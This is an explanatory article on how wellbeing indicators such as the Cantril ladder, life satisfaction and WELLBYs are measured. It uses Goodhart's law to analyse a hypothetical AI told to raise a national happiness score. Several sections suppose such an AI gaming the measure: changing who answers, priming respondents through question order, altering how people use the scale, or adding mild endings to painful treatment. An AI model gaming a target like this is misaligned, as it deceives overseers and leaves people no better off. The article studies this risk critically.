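# Goodhart effects on measured wellbeing when an AI optimizes happiness indicators

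## What do wellbeing measures record, and what is Goodhart's law?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Nobody can measure it directly, so governments and researchers use indicators, which are recorded numbers that stand in for it, such as an average survey score. Goodhart's law is the observation that once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to track. This could happen to a wellbeing indicator if, for example, a government told an AI system to raise the country's average life satisfaction from 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

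A two-point rise would be large. Among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, life evaluations have fallen by an average of 0.86 points on a similar scale over roughly two decades. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, treat that fall as large enough to need a special explanation. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, describe a West German study in which a rise in regional unemployment from about 4% to almost 20% was associated with a loss of 0.56 points among private-sector employees. To reach 8, the AI would have to improve people's lives enormously or find some other way to raise the score.

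### Wellbeing and its indicators

Philosophers disagree about what the AI should raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses a standard division of theories into three families, which goes back to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonist theories, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. On objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

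A survey score is none of these things. Suppose everyone in the country began answering 8 after a change that didn't affect their feelings, unmet desires or friendships. The target score would be reached, but no one would be better off according to any of the three theories.

People who publish wellbeing figures sometimes pick a theory of wellbeing without much argument. The World Happiness Report defines wellbeing as an inner subjective state and holds that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help people feel good, which is close to hedonism. But it ranks countries by their answers to a question that does not mention feelings.

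### The questions people answer

That question is called the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst possible at the bottom. They ask on which step "you personally feel you stand at this time". The question doesn't use the words "happiness", "wellbeing" or "satisfaction", which makes it easier to translate.

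The ladder and the life satisfaction question are both evaluative measures, which record a person's overall judgement of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), guidance for national statistics offices, words the life satisfaction question this way: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers range from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD chose "these days" to draw out a considered judgement instead of a passing mood, and it advises offices with room for only one wellbeing question to ask this one.

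Experienced measures aim to record mood itself. In experience sampling, a device prompts people during an ordinary day to record how they feel at that moment. This is expensive with large groups, so Kahneman, Krueger and others devised a substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method, in which participants recall the previous day activity by activity and rate their feelings during each. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health gives a sample item, "Indicate to what extent you felt happy during specific activities of your day", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Kahneman and colleagues' *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) compared the reconstructions of 909 employed women with established results from experience sampling and found that they corresponded closely.

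Ordinary household surveys only have room for a cruder measure. In the OECD module, people rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, from not "at all" to "all of the time". Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD considers the module unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

Eudaimonic measures cover meaning, purpose, growth and functioning. The shortest has a single item, in which people rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". Longer scales break the idea into parts. In one by the psychologists Carol Ryff and Corey Keyes, people say whether they agree or disagree with statements such as "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing and growth." Researchers also infer wellbeing from brain scans, facial expressions and the words people post online or type into search engines.

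People's reports of their own wellbeing carry information. Frey and Stutzer note that people who report high wellbeing smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, and that their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. But Frey and Stutzer add that a reported score can stand in for a person's welfare only if the standards behind the judgement are ones the person would want to use in pursuing their own idea of a good life. A measure can meet that condition in an ordinary survey and fail it after someone has manipulated those standards. Even without interference, different wellbeing measures do not always rise and fall together.

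### From answers to a national figure

For the World Happiness Report, the polling company Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries, and the report ranks countries by their average ladder score over three years. It also lists six factors that account for more than three quarters of the variation in scores across countries and years: income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and freedom from corruption. The report does not use these factors to calculate the scores.

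A country that raised its GDP without changing its people's answers would not rise in the ranking. The UAE government (2026), which advertises its 21st place and its score of 6.8, incorrectly describes the ranking as based on criteria such as GDP per capita and life expectancy.

The UK's statistics office, the ONS, has asked four questions since April 2011, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

- how satisfied people are with their lives at present;
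- how worthwhile they find the things they do;
- how happy they were on the previous day;
- how anxious they were on the previous day.

The ONS publishes an average for each of the four measures and the share of people in each band. For life satisfaction, 0 to 4 counts as low and 9 or 10 as very high. The ONS advises against merging the four into one number, because each matters separately. It has paused its main annual series because too few people were responding to the underlying survey for reliable estimates. Monthly figures from a different survey continue.

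Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index combines 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, education, time use, community vitality and governance, into a single number. *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), from the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies, reports that interviewers spent a little over an hour and a half with each of 11,052 people for the 2022 edition. Each indicator has a sufficiency level, such as an income of 1.5 times the poverty line, eight hours' sleep, or health that the person rates as "very good", according to an article in the Bhutanese newspaper Kuensel. Anyone who reaches sufficiency in at least 66% of the indicators, after weighting, counts as happy. In 2022 that was 48.1% of the population, and the index stood at 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1.

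Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widowed farmer, was one of those who qualified, with a score of 71%. She cannot read, has little money and loses crops to monkeys and boar, but she is healthy, devout and close to her neighbours. The index does not depend on whether she calls herself happy. An earlier edition of the World Happiness Report noted that the 2010 index left out the direct "How happy am I?" questions, although the survey had asked them.

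Analysts can also put a monetary value on life satisfaction. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics developed it, and the British Treasury has adopted it for appraising policies. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, analysts first estimate how much a policy changes life satisfaction, then value each WELLBY at £13,000, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000 in 2019 prices. The Centre puts the current value at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

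In a country of ten million people, the opening case's rise from 6 to 8 would come to 20 million WELLBYs a year, worth £260 billion at the £13,000 rate. The first step requires evidence that the policy caused the change in answers, but no separate evidence that the answers changed because people's lives changed.

### The case for a headline number

In *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, David Frayman of LSE argues for using wellbeing figures to steer policy. He argues that official analysis captures only some of the non-monetary effects of policies on people's lives, and that a fuller account would let governments spend more rationally.

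In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, a discussion paper for the IZA network of labour economists, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) make the most developed recent case for this use of wellbeing measures. They start by noting that GDP leaves out unpaid care, leisure and how income is distributed. Spending figures can also be misleading, since higher food prices can raise household spending without making anyone better off.

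More than 70% of OECD countries have responded with dashboards, which are sets of separate indicators for areas such as health, jobs and safety. Burger and colleagues think dashboards have failed to displace GDP because they contain dozens of numbers with no agreed weights, so politicians can quote whichever ones suit them and nobody can say whether things have improved overall. Life satisfaction gives one number, and the people answering decide for themselves what counts. Statisticians can then analyze the answers to find which conditions matter most. Burger and colleagues give the example of American women, who report less happiness than in the 1970s although many of their measured conditions have improved. A list of conditions chosen by experts would have recorded the improvements but not the decline in happiness.

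They would keep the dashboard below the headline measure, partly because they acknowledge that life satisfaction has gaps. People adjust to better conditions and stop reporting the gain, and the scale ends at 10. A high average can also hide inequality or be achieved in ways that harm later generations.

They also consider the worry that people might answer strategically to influence politics. They reply that they know of no evidence for this, and that the headline measure would not be the only policy target anyway, since officials could aim at the underlying conditions. That is a reasonable reply for a statistics office, but it gives no protection in the opening case, where the AI is instructed to raise the headline measure itself. Frey and Stutzer share much of the enthusiasm for the data but reject maximizing a national happiness total. They argue that doing so ignores the incentives of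 those in power and reduces citizens to "metric stations". They would rather use the research to improve the ways people express their preferences.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For instance, a central bank may notice that the quantity of money and the level of spending move together. If it then restricts the quantity of money to steer spending, banks and borrowers look for forms of credit that fall outside the official definition of money, and the relationship weakens.

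The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, from another field. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing about accountability, generalized the law to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, gave it the wording now usually quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as universities come to expect it of everyone.

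Goodhart described a tendency that appears under pressure, but Strathern's sentence leaves out both qualifications. Taken literally, it is too strong, because an exam that teachers drill their pupils for can still separate those who know some chemistry from those who know none. How much a measure degrades depends on how hard people try to raise it and what ways they can find to do so without improving the thing it measures.

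The links between life satisfaction answers and smiling, sleep or suicide are the kind of statistical regularity that Goodhart's law describes. Researchers found them in surveys where usually nobody was trying to raise the scores. They are good evidence of what a score of 8 means under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of what it would mean after a determined effort to produce 8s. The links can fail in several ways, some of which involve no cheating.

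### What it means for an AI to optimize a score

An optimizer is any agent, human or AI, that picks actions because they raise a given score. A minister trying to raise a country's place in a ranking can be one. An AI system can optimize by planning, which means predicting how each possible action would affect the score and taking the one with the highest predicted score. Its engineers can also build in the tendency through training. They let the system act many times, assign each attempt a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Neither procedure requires the system to be malicious or to understand what the score is for.

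In the opening case, the score is an average of survey answers. An AI could raise it by treating depression or creating jobs, since both should lead people to give higher answers. It could also change who takes part in the survey, what people have on their minds when the interviewer calls, or what they think a 10 requires. The last of these alters the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns an inner state into a number. Corrupting a report means raising the recorded score in a way that does not raise wellbeing.

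An optimizer ranks all these actions by their predicted effect on the survey average. A real system would probably also be trained in other ways, for example not to deceive people, and its operators could forbid particular actions. These restrictions would rule out some actions, but the system would still choose among the rest by their predicted effect on the average.

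## Do the different measures of wellbeing agree?

If the government in the opening case had asked the AI to improve people's moods during the day, or their sense of purpose, instead of their life satisfaction, the AI might have ranked its options differently, even without corrupting any reports. In most surveys, people who are more satisfied with their lives also tend to feel better during the day and find their lives more meaningful. But the choice of measure changes the answers to some large questions, such as how much unemployment harms people and whether life is better in rich countries than in poor ones.

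### Income

The best-known disagreement concerns money. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a 2008 and 2009 Gallup survey of Americans. People rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment, worry or sadness.

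Ladder scores rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. People in households earning over $120,000 a year scored 0.23 of a step higher than those earning $90,000 to $120,000, who scored 0.23 higher than those earning $60,000 to $90,000. Daily feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000. The measure of positive feelings differed by about a third of a percentage point between the two richest groups. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness". If they were right, and if income causes these differences, an AI targeting the ladder would keep raising people's incomes past $75,000, while an AI targeting daily feelings would stop there.

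Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, did not find the plateau. He used experience sampling, in which smartphones prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1.7 million reports, average mood rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate above $80,000 as below it. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but their life satisfaction rose with income as it did in representative surveys.

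Killingsworth suggested that the plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. A person who already answers "yes" to a question about happiness has no way to report becoming happier. In the studies that found a plateau, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest participants were already at the top of the scale, compared with 5.5% in his data.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares happier and unhappier people within each income group, not just the group averages. Among the unhappiest 15% or so, mood improved with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile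 it barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, mood rose faster at high incomes than at low ones.

The three researchers think the misery that remains at incomes above $100,000 may be a kind that money does not relieve, such as bereavement or clinical depression. They also concluded that the yes-or-no questions had in effect measured unhappiness, because the questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

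Average mood and life satisfaction differ less in how they relate to income than they seemed to in 2010. Both rise with income, though life satisfaction has the stronger correlation (0.17, against 0.09 for mood). The reanalysis also shows that results depend heavily on the details of a scale. An AI scored on the yes-or-no questions would not raise its score by making a cheerful person more cheerful, whereas one scored on average mood could keep raising its score by enriching people who were already happy, while the unhappiest people with high incomes became no happier.

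Mood differs only slightly with income. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. These figures compare different people at one time, so they do not establish what would happen if an AI raised someone's income.

The measures differ more sharply for other circumstances. Kahneman and Deaton compared the effect of each circumstance with that of having a high income, which meant a roughly fourfold difference in income. A college degree went with about half as large a gain on the ladder as a high income, but almost no gain in positive feelings. Spending the previous day alone went with a loss of positive feelings about seven times the size of the income effect, while the loss on the ladder was only three quarters of the income effect. Part of that contrast may come from timing, since people reported their feelings for the same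 day they had spent alone.

### Unemployment

The gap between how people rate their lives and how they feel from day to day is widest for the unemployed. In *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. The employed rated their life satisfaction at 7.11 out of 10 on average, and the unemployed at 4.58. This 2.5-point difference is larger than the rise the AI was asked to produce in the opening case.

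The researchers also used the Day Reconstruction Method, with four positive feelings, such as "relaxed", and four negative ones, such as "stressed", to rate for each activity. Subtracting the average negative rating from the average positive rating gives a number called net affect. The researchers weighted the net affect of each activity by its share of the waking day and added up the results:

net affect for the day = sum over activities of (share of waking time × net affect during the activity)

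Employed people scored 4.23 and unemployed people 4.24. Two other summaries of the day, including the share of time when a person's strongest feeling was negative, also showed no significant difference between the groups.

Two effects had cancelled out. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people during nearly every activity they shared. Their net affect while eating, for example, was 5.00, against 6.17 for the employed. But the employed averaged almost six hours a day at work, where their net affect was 2.72, the lowest for any of their activities. The unemployed had more time for pleasant activities such as socializing, which took up 1 hour 42 minutes of their day, against 53 minutes for the employed. Knabe and colleagues estimated that an employed person who kept the same timetable but felt as the unemployed do would lose 0.45 points of net affect, and would gain back 0.46 by switching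 to the timetable of the unemployed. On Sundays, when most employees were also free, the employed felt better.

Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to unemployment in their daily routines but still think a good life includes a job, so they judge their own lives harshly when asked.

The sample was not representative. Interviewers approached unemployed people in job centres, and only about 15% took part, so the most miserable may have stayed away. Later studies using national surveys had mixed results. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) used a representative British survey and found that unemployed people enjoyed their days more on average than employed people but were much less satisfied with their lives. That analysis included only 123 unemployed people. In the United States, Krueger and Mueller found that unemployed people felt more sadness and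 pain over the whole day, while Dolan and colleagues, using later rounds of the same survey, found no overall difference in feelings.

Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, traced that conflict to definitions. Of the feelings in the survey, only sadness and pain were worse among the unemployed, so the result depends on which feelings a researcher counts. It also depends on who counts as unemployed, because people who had lost a job against their will felt worse than people who had left one or had just started looking.

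The large gap in life satisfaction appears in all these countries, but a gap in daily feelings appears only under some definitions. An AI targeting life satisfaction would make jobs a priority. An AI targeting daily enjoyment would gain little on its measure by finding unemployed people work, and might score lower. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe warn governments against concluding that jobs matter little, because hardly anything harms life satisfaction as much as losing a job, and people need money for rent and food.

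### Remembered and experienced feelings

Many surveys ask people how they felt over some past period, so the answers also depend on memory. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) tested how well patients remembered the pain of a colonoscopy, which was often painful in those days. Patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the procedure as a whole.

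The later ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. The length of the procedure, which ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour, made almost no difference, an effect psychologists call duration neglect.

If the rule is right, a doctor could make a patient remember a procedure as less unpleasant by adding a less painful period at the end. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested this on 682 patients in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For a random half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 4.9 for the others.

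Total pain and remembered pain can move in opposite directions. Suppose a patient's pain peaks at 8 out of 10 and is 7 in the final minute. If memory is the average of the peak and the end, the patient will remember the pain as 7.5. Three more minutes of pain at level 2 would add 6 points to the sum of the minute-by-minute ratings, but lower the remembered pain to 5, the average of 8 and 2.

Killingsworth cites this research as a reason for asking people how they feel at the time. An AI scored on patients' memories could do well by adding mild endings without easing the worst of the treatment. It could do the same for a hospital stay or a day in a care home if people give an overall rating afterwards. The effect in the trial was modest, though, and a better memory is worth something to the person who has it. Patients who had the longer procedure were also slightly more likely to return in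 later years for another colonoscopy, which can catch cancer early. A person might reasonably accept three more minutes of discomfort for that. An AI maximizing remembered comfort would add the three minutes even if the patient gained nothing else.

### Meaning and national rankings

Countries with higher life satisfaction can score lower on eudaimonic measures, such as meaning in life. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) compared 132 countries and found that life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich countries, while meaning was higher in poor ones. According to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, the data came from a 2007 Gallup poll of more than 140,000 people that included the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos and Senegal were near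 the top for meaning, according to an article by the journalist Julie Beck quoted in The Dish's *Rich In Meaning* (2014).

People in poorer countries were more religious, which helped to explain their greater sense of meaning even after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, birth rates and individualism. Within the United States, however, they found that the international pattern was reversed, and people who were more satisfied with their lives also reported more meaning.

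The Global Flourishing Study, a survey designed to follow the same people for five years, covers more aspects of life. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first results, from about 203,000 people in 22 countries and territories, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. They averaged the answers to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, to get a score from 0 to 10.

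Indonesia came first with 8.10 and Japan last with 5.89, and both kept those places when the researchers left out the two questions about money worries. Including those questions lowered Mexico from second to fourth and Brazil from ninth to fifteenth, and raised Hong Kong from sixteenth to eleventh and Sweden from eighteenth to thirteenth. Many averages in the middle of the table are close together, so small changes in score can move a country several places.

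Even among evaluative measures, researchers have not settled on one question. The World Happiness Report uses the ladder, while the OECD recommends life satisfaction. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* that few studies have compared these questions directly, because many surveys include only one. The Global Flourishing Study included both, along with a third: "In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel?"

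### Three programmes and three winners

Suppose that the AI in the opening case can afford one of three programmes, each for 100,000 people:

- Guaranteed jobs would give unemployed people full-time work, much of it dull.
- Pain relief and company would treat people's headaches and arrange visits for those who spend their days alone.
- Hospice volunteering would train people to sit with the dying, which they would find tiring and sad but worth doing.

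The scores below are invented, but those for jobs and pain relief follow the general pattern of the German and American findings. Each score is the average change per participant on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Programme | Life satisfaction | Feelings during the day | Sense that life is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed jobs | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Pain relief and company | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
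| Hospice volunteering | +0.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

An AI targeting life satisfaction would choose the jobs, one targeting daily feelings would choose pain relief and company, and one targeting meaning would choose the hospice. None of these choices involves gaming the measure, and each programme does participants some good. Averaging the three measures doesn't settle which programme is best, because equal weights favour the jobs, while counting daily feelings double favours pain relief and company.

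The choice of measure may not matter much for one modest programme, but it matters more if the AI goes on to reorganize the country around its score. An AI that optimized strongly for life satisfaction would target whatever people think of when they judge their lives as a whole, such as having a job or a degree, and would neglect how they feel from hour to hour. It might also neglect their homes. According to a textbook summary in Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing*, people who move to better housing can become lastingly more satisfied with their housing, but their overall life satisfaction often changes little. The summary suggests that people give their homes little thought when they judge their lives, though noise, crowding and damp still affect them every day.

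An AI that optimized daily feelings would reduce the time people spend on work, commuting and housework, which all score badly in time diaries. Some of that would be welcome, but the AI would also have a reason to steer people away from anything that is hard for years before it brings benefits. Kahneman and Deaton found more stress, sadness and worry among people with children at home, so an AI that treated that correlation as causal might discourage people from having children, including people who badly want them.

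An AI that tried to maximize reported meaning would have little reason to relieve poverty, since people in poor countries already report plenty of meaning. It might promote religion instead, whether or not people believed in it. Oishi and Diener's results show that a high score for meaning is compatible with hardship that almost anyone would want to escape. They do not show that poverty gives people meaning or that a government could supply meaning by making people more devout.

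### Why strong correlations are not enough

A defender of wellbeing measures can reply that such conflicts are the exception. Killingsworth found a correlation of 0.61 between people's average mood and their life satisfaction when he measured both on similar scales. The correlations in the other studies are lower, at about 0.3, but those studies relied on a single day's feelings, which are a noisy guide to how a person usually feels. Noise makes any correlation look weaker. With few exceptions, the circumstances that Kahneman and Deaton examined affected the ladder and daily feelings in the same direction, and illness and loneliness, for example, were bad for both.

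Answers to the Global Flourishing Study's questions are also correlated within countries. Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people who score high on one question tend to score high on the rest, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for most of the countries. Lomas and colleagues cite earlier work by Helliwell and others, which found that the ladder and life satisfaction had very similar relationships with the conditions of people's lives, and that the average of the two gave a clearer picture than either alone.

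This is a good reply for a government making ordinary changes. If the government reduces chronic pain or loneliness, it can expect most measures to improve, so its choice of measure doesn't matter much. The reply is weaker for an AI that searches for the action that scores highest on one measure.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that mood and life satisfaction both follow a bell curve and have Killingsworth's correlation of 0.61. About one person in 740 has life satisfaction at least three standard deviations above average. For someone right at that threshold, the best guess for mood is 0.61 × 3, or about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the chance that mood is also at least three standard deviations above average is only about 7%. The same reasoning applies to policies. If an AI compares thousands of policies and picks the one that raises life satisfaction most, that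 policy will probably be good for mood, but it is unlikely to be the best one for mood.

Countries show the same pattern. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, an analysis of 1.2 million people in 162 countries, compares average ladder scores with a broader flourishing index. The two correlate at 0.75, but the three countries with the highest ladder scores, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, rank 13th, 22nd and 12th on flourishing. All three are still near the top, so the disagreement here is mild.

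The arithmetic is valid only if the correlation stays the same while the AI acts, and it may not. Mood, satisfaction and meaning are correlated partly because the same things, such as good health and close relationships, improve all of them. An AI can look for actions that improve one and leave the others unchanged, and the more of these actions it takes, the less the old correlation applies.

Correlations can also change as people's circumstances do. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with little money depend more on a sense of meaning to feel happy, because they cannot afford many other sources of happiness, such as extraordinary experiences or hiring someone to do their chores. If this is right, an AI that made everyone richer would weaken the link between happiness and meaning, and a rise in happiness would become weaker evidence that people's lives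 had become more meaningful.

Oishi and Diener's contrasting results within and between countries could mislead an AI in a similar way. From American data alone, the AI would learn that satisfaction and meaning rise together. If it then made the country richer to raise satisfaction, and religion declined at the same time, people could become more satisfied with their lives but find them less meaningful.

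## What changes people's answers without changing their lives?

A government that has settled on one measure still has to work out what a change in the score means. A person's answer depends on how they think or feel about their life, and also on the reporting function that turns this inner state into a number. In its simplest form, that function is:

reported score = shift + stretch × inner state

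Suppose a man's satisfaction with his life stays at 6. With a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, he answers 6. If something makes him rate more generously, raising the shift to 1, he answers 7, though his life hasn't improved. Real reporting functions are less tidy. For example, many people round to 5 or 10, and some never answer above 8 on principle.

### Question order

Some of the best evidence on question order comes from Gallup's daily survey of about 1,000 Americans, which Kahneman and Deaton used to study income. Because 2008 was an election year, interviewers began with political questions, such as how people planned to vote, and then went straight to the Cantril ladder. Gallup noticed that ladder scores shifted when it changed the political questions, so in January 2009 it began an experiment. A random half of respondents still heard the political questions first, and the other half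 started with the ladder.

The economist Angus Deaton found that the political questions lowered the average score by about 0.6 of a step. In the same data, losing a job lowered a person's score by only slightly more, so about three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to younger ones.

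On 6 April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the two halves of the sample fell to less than 0.1 of a step. The national average rose by as much as the usual link between income and ladder scores would predict if income per person had more than doubled. A reader of the uncorrected figures would have concluded that Americans had recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. In Deaton's corrected figures, they had not recovered by the end of 2010. Gallup later revised its 2008 averages slightly upwards.

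The order of questions can affect answers even when politics isn't involved. In a phone survey in Myanmar described in *How happy are you?*, researchers randomly assigned people to answer the happiness questions at the beginning or end of the interview. Those asked at the end were 7 percentage points more likely to say they were happy, and the result held up in a second round.

### Interviewers and the people they reach

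People often give more positive answers to an interviewer than in an online survey. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) randomly assigned 3,003 Americans to answer the same questions by phone or online. On the phone, 62% said they were "very satisfied" with their family life, compared with 44% online. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%. The likely reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that will make a good impression. But answers to a question about how happy people were did not differ significantly, so the size of the bias depends on the question.

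These differences matter when a statistics office changes its methods, often to save money. In Flanders, average life satisfaction was steady at 7.6 in face-to-face interviews from 2008 to 2018, and at 7.3 from 2021 to 2024, after the statistics office had switched to self-completed questionnaires. Verlet and Callens (2025), in *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders*, leave open whether the switch caused the fall, and the pandemic came between the two periods. A drop of 0.3 is more than half the loss that accompanied the steep rise in West German unemployment.

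Social desirability does not explain every difference between interview methods. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) found that people in the UK reported higher wellbeing by phone than face to face, although an interviewer in the room should, if anything, put more pressure on people to seem content. The survey did not randomly assign people to the two methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

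Averages also depend on who answers. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a review of how economists use wellbeing surveys, gives response rates of 17% for the UK's official wellbeing questions in early 2023 and roughly 11% for Gallup's daily survey. It also describes a study by Heffetz and Rabin of how many phone calls it took to reach each person in an American survey. Men and women were about equally happy among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were harder to reach, and the gap grew with the number of calls. A survey that stopped after one or two calls would have missed this difference.

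### Passing moods

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people who have to judge their whole lives in a few seconds use their current mood as a shortcut. For one experiment in their 1983 paper *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, they interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported less satisfaction with their lives when it was raining, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people who were thinking about the rain blamed it for their low mood, and so discounted that mood when judging their lives.

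The famous weather study split 84 participants among six conditions, or about 14 people in each. Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) matched the answers of more than a million Americans to the weather on the day of the interview and found no reliable link. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap et al., 2017) reported nine studies that tried to change people's moods before asking about life satisfaction, and the effects were small and inconsistent.

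*Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, an experience-sampling study from 2024, found that people's feelings and their satisfaction move together from one moment to the next. But this is only a correlation, and good news can improve a person's mood and their life at the same time. The evidence as a whole suggests that an AI would gain little by cheering people up just before the interviewer called. It would probably gain more by influencing what they were thinking about, as Gallup did by accident.

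### The wording of the ladder

The picture of a ladder makes people think about status. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, gave 1,581 British adults one of five versions of the question and asked them to describe what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original wording, 17.3% of the words they used came from standard lists of terms for power and money. The share was 6.0 percentage points lower without the ladder, and 10.3 points lower without the ladder or the words "bottom" and "top". People wrote more about relationships, peace and balance when 10 stood for "the most harmonious life".

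Participants also said which level they would like to be on. The average was 8.4 with the original wording and 8.9 without the ladder. Fewer than a third of those who saw the original wording wanted a 10, although analysts usually assume that everyone would like to reach the top. If these answers are typical, an AI that moved everyone to 10 would move most people past the level they want. The study does not show how much a change of wording would move a country's average score. Even with the original wording, most of the words people used had nothing to do with power or money.

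The life satisfaction question avoids the image of a ladder. It is also more closely related than the ladder question to a broader measure of how well people are doing, according to *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026). But wording cannot explain all the disagreement between surveys. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares country rankings from three international surveys. When Gallup asked the same people both questions, the two rankings of countries had a correlation of 0.92. In the Global Flourishing Study, the correlation was below 0.6, and Egypt ranked near the top for life satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder.

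Two surveys can disagree even when they use almost the same words. African countries scored 1.8 points higher on average for life satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll, a gap nearly as large as the rise the government in the opening case wanted. The interviews did not all take place in the same years. Still, the economist considered several simple explanations, including rapid change within countries, translation and question order, but none fitted all the comparisons, and the cause of gaps this large is still unknown.

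### One person's 7 and another's 7

People also differ in how they use a scale. According to the summaries in Replication Index, people in East Asia tend to choose moderate answers and people in Latin America often choose the top one. These habits may partly explain why East Asian countries score lower than their incomes would predict and Latin American countries score higher. Small differences in a ranking therefore mean little. UCLA Anderson Review's *How-To Guide for Happiness Surveys, Which Increasingly Drive Public Policy* points out that Finland may not be the happiest country in the world.

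Benjamin, Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball want surveys to measure how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which everyone should answer the same way if they use the scale the same way. One such question shows a grey circle and asks how dark it is from 0 to 100. Suppose Ana rates the circle 70 and her life satisfaction 80, while Ben rates the same circle 50 and his life satisfaction 70. If each of them shifts all their answers by a fixed amount, the ratings to compare are Ana's life satisfaction, 10 points above her circle rating, and Ben's, 20 points above his. Ben may therefore be more satisfied than Ana, even though he gave his life satisfaction a lower number.

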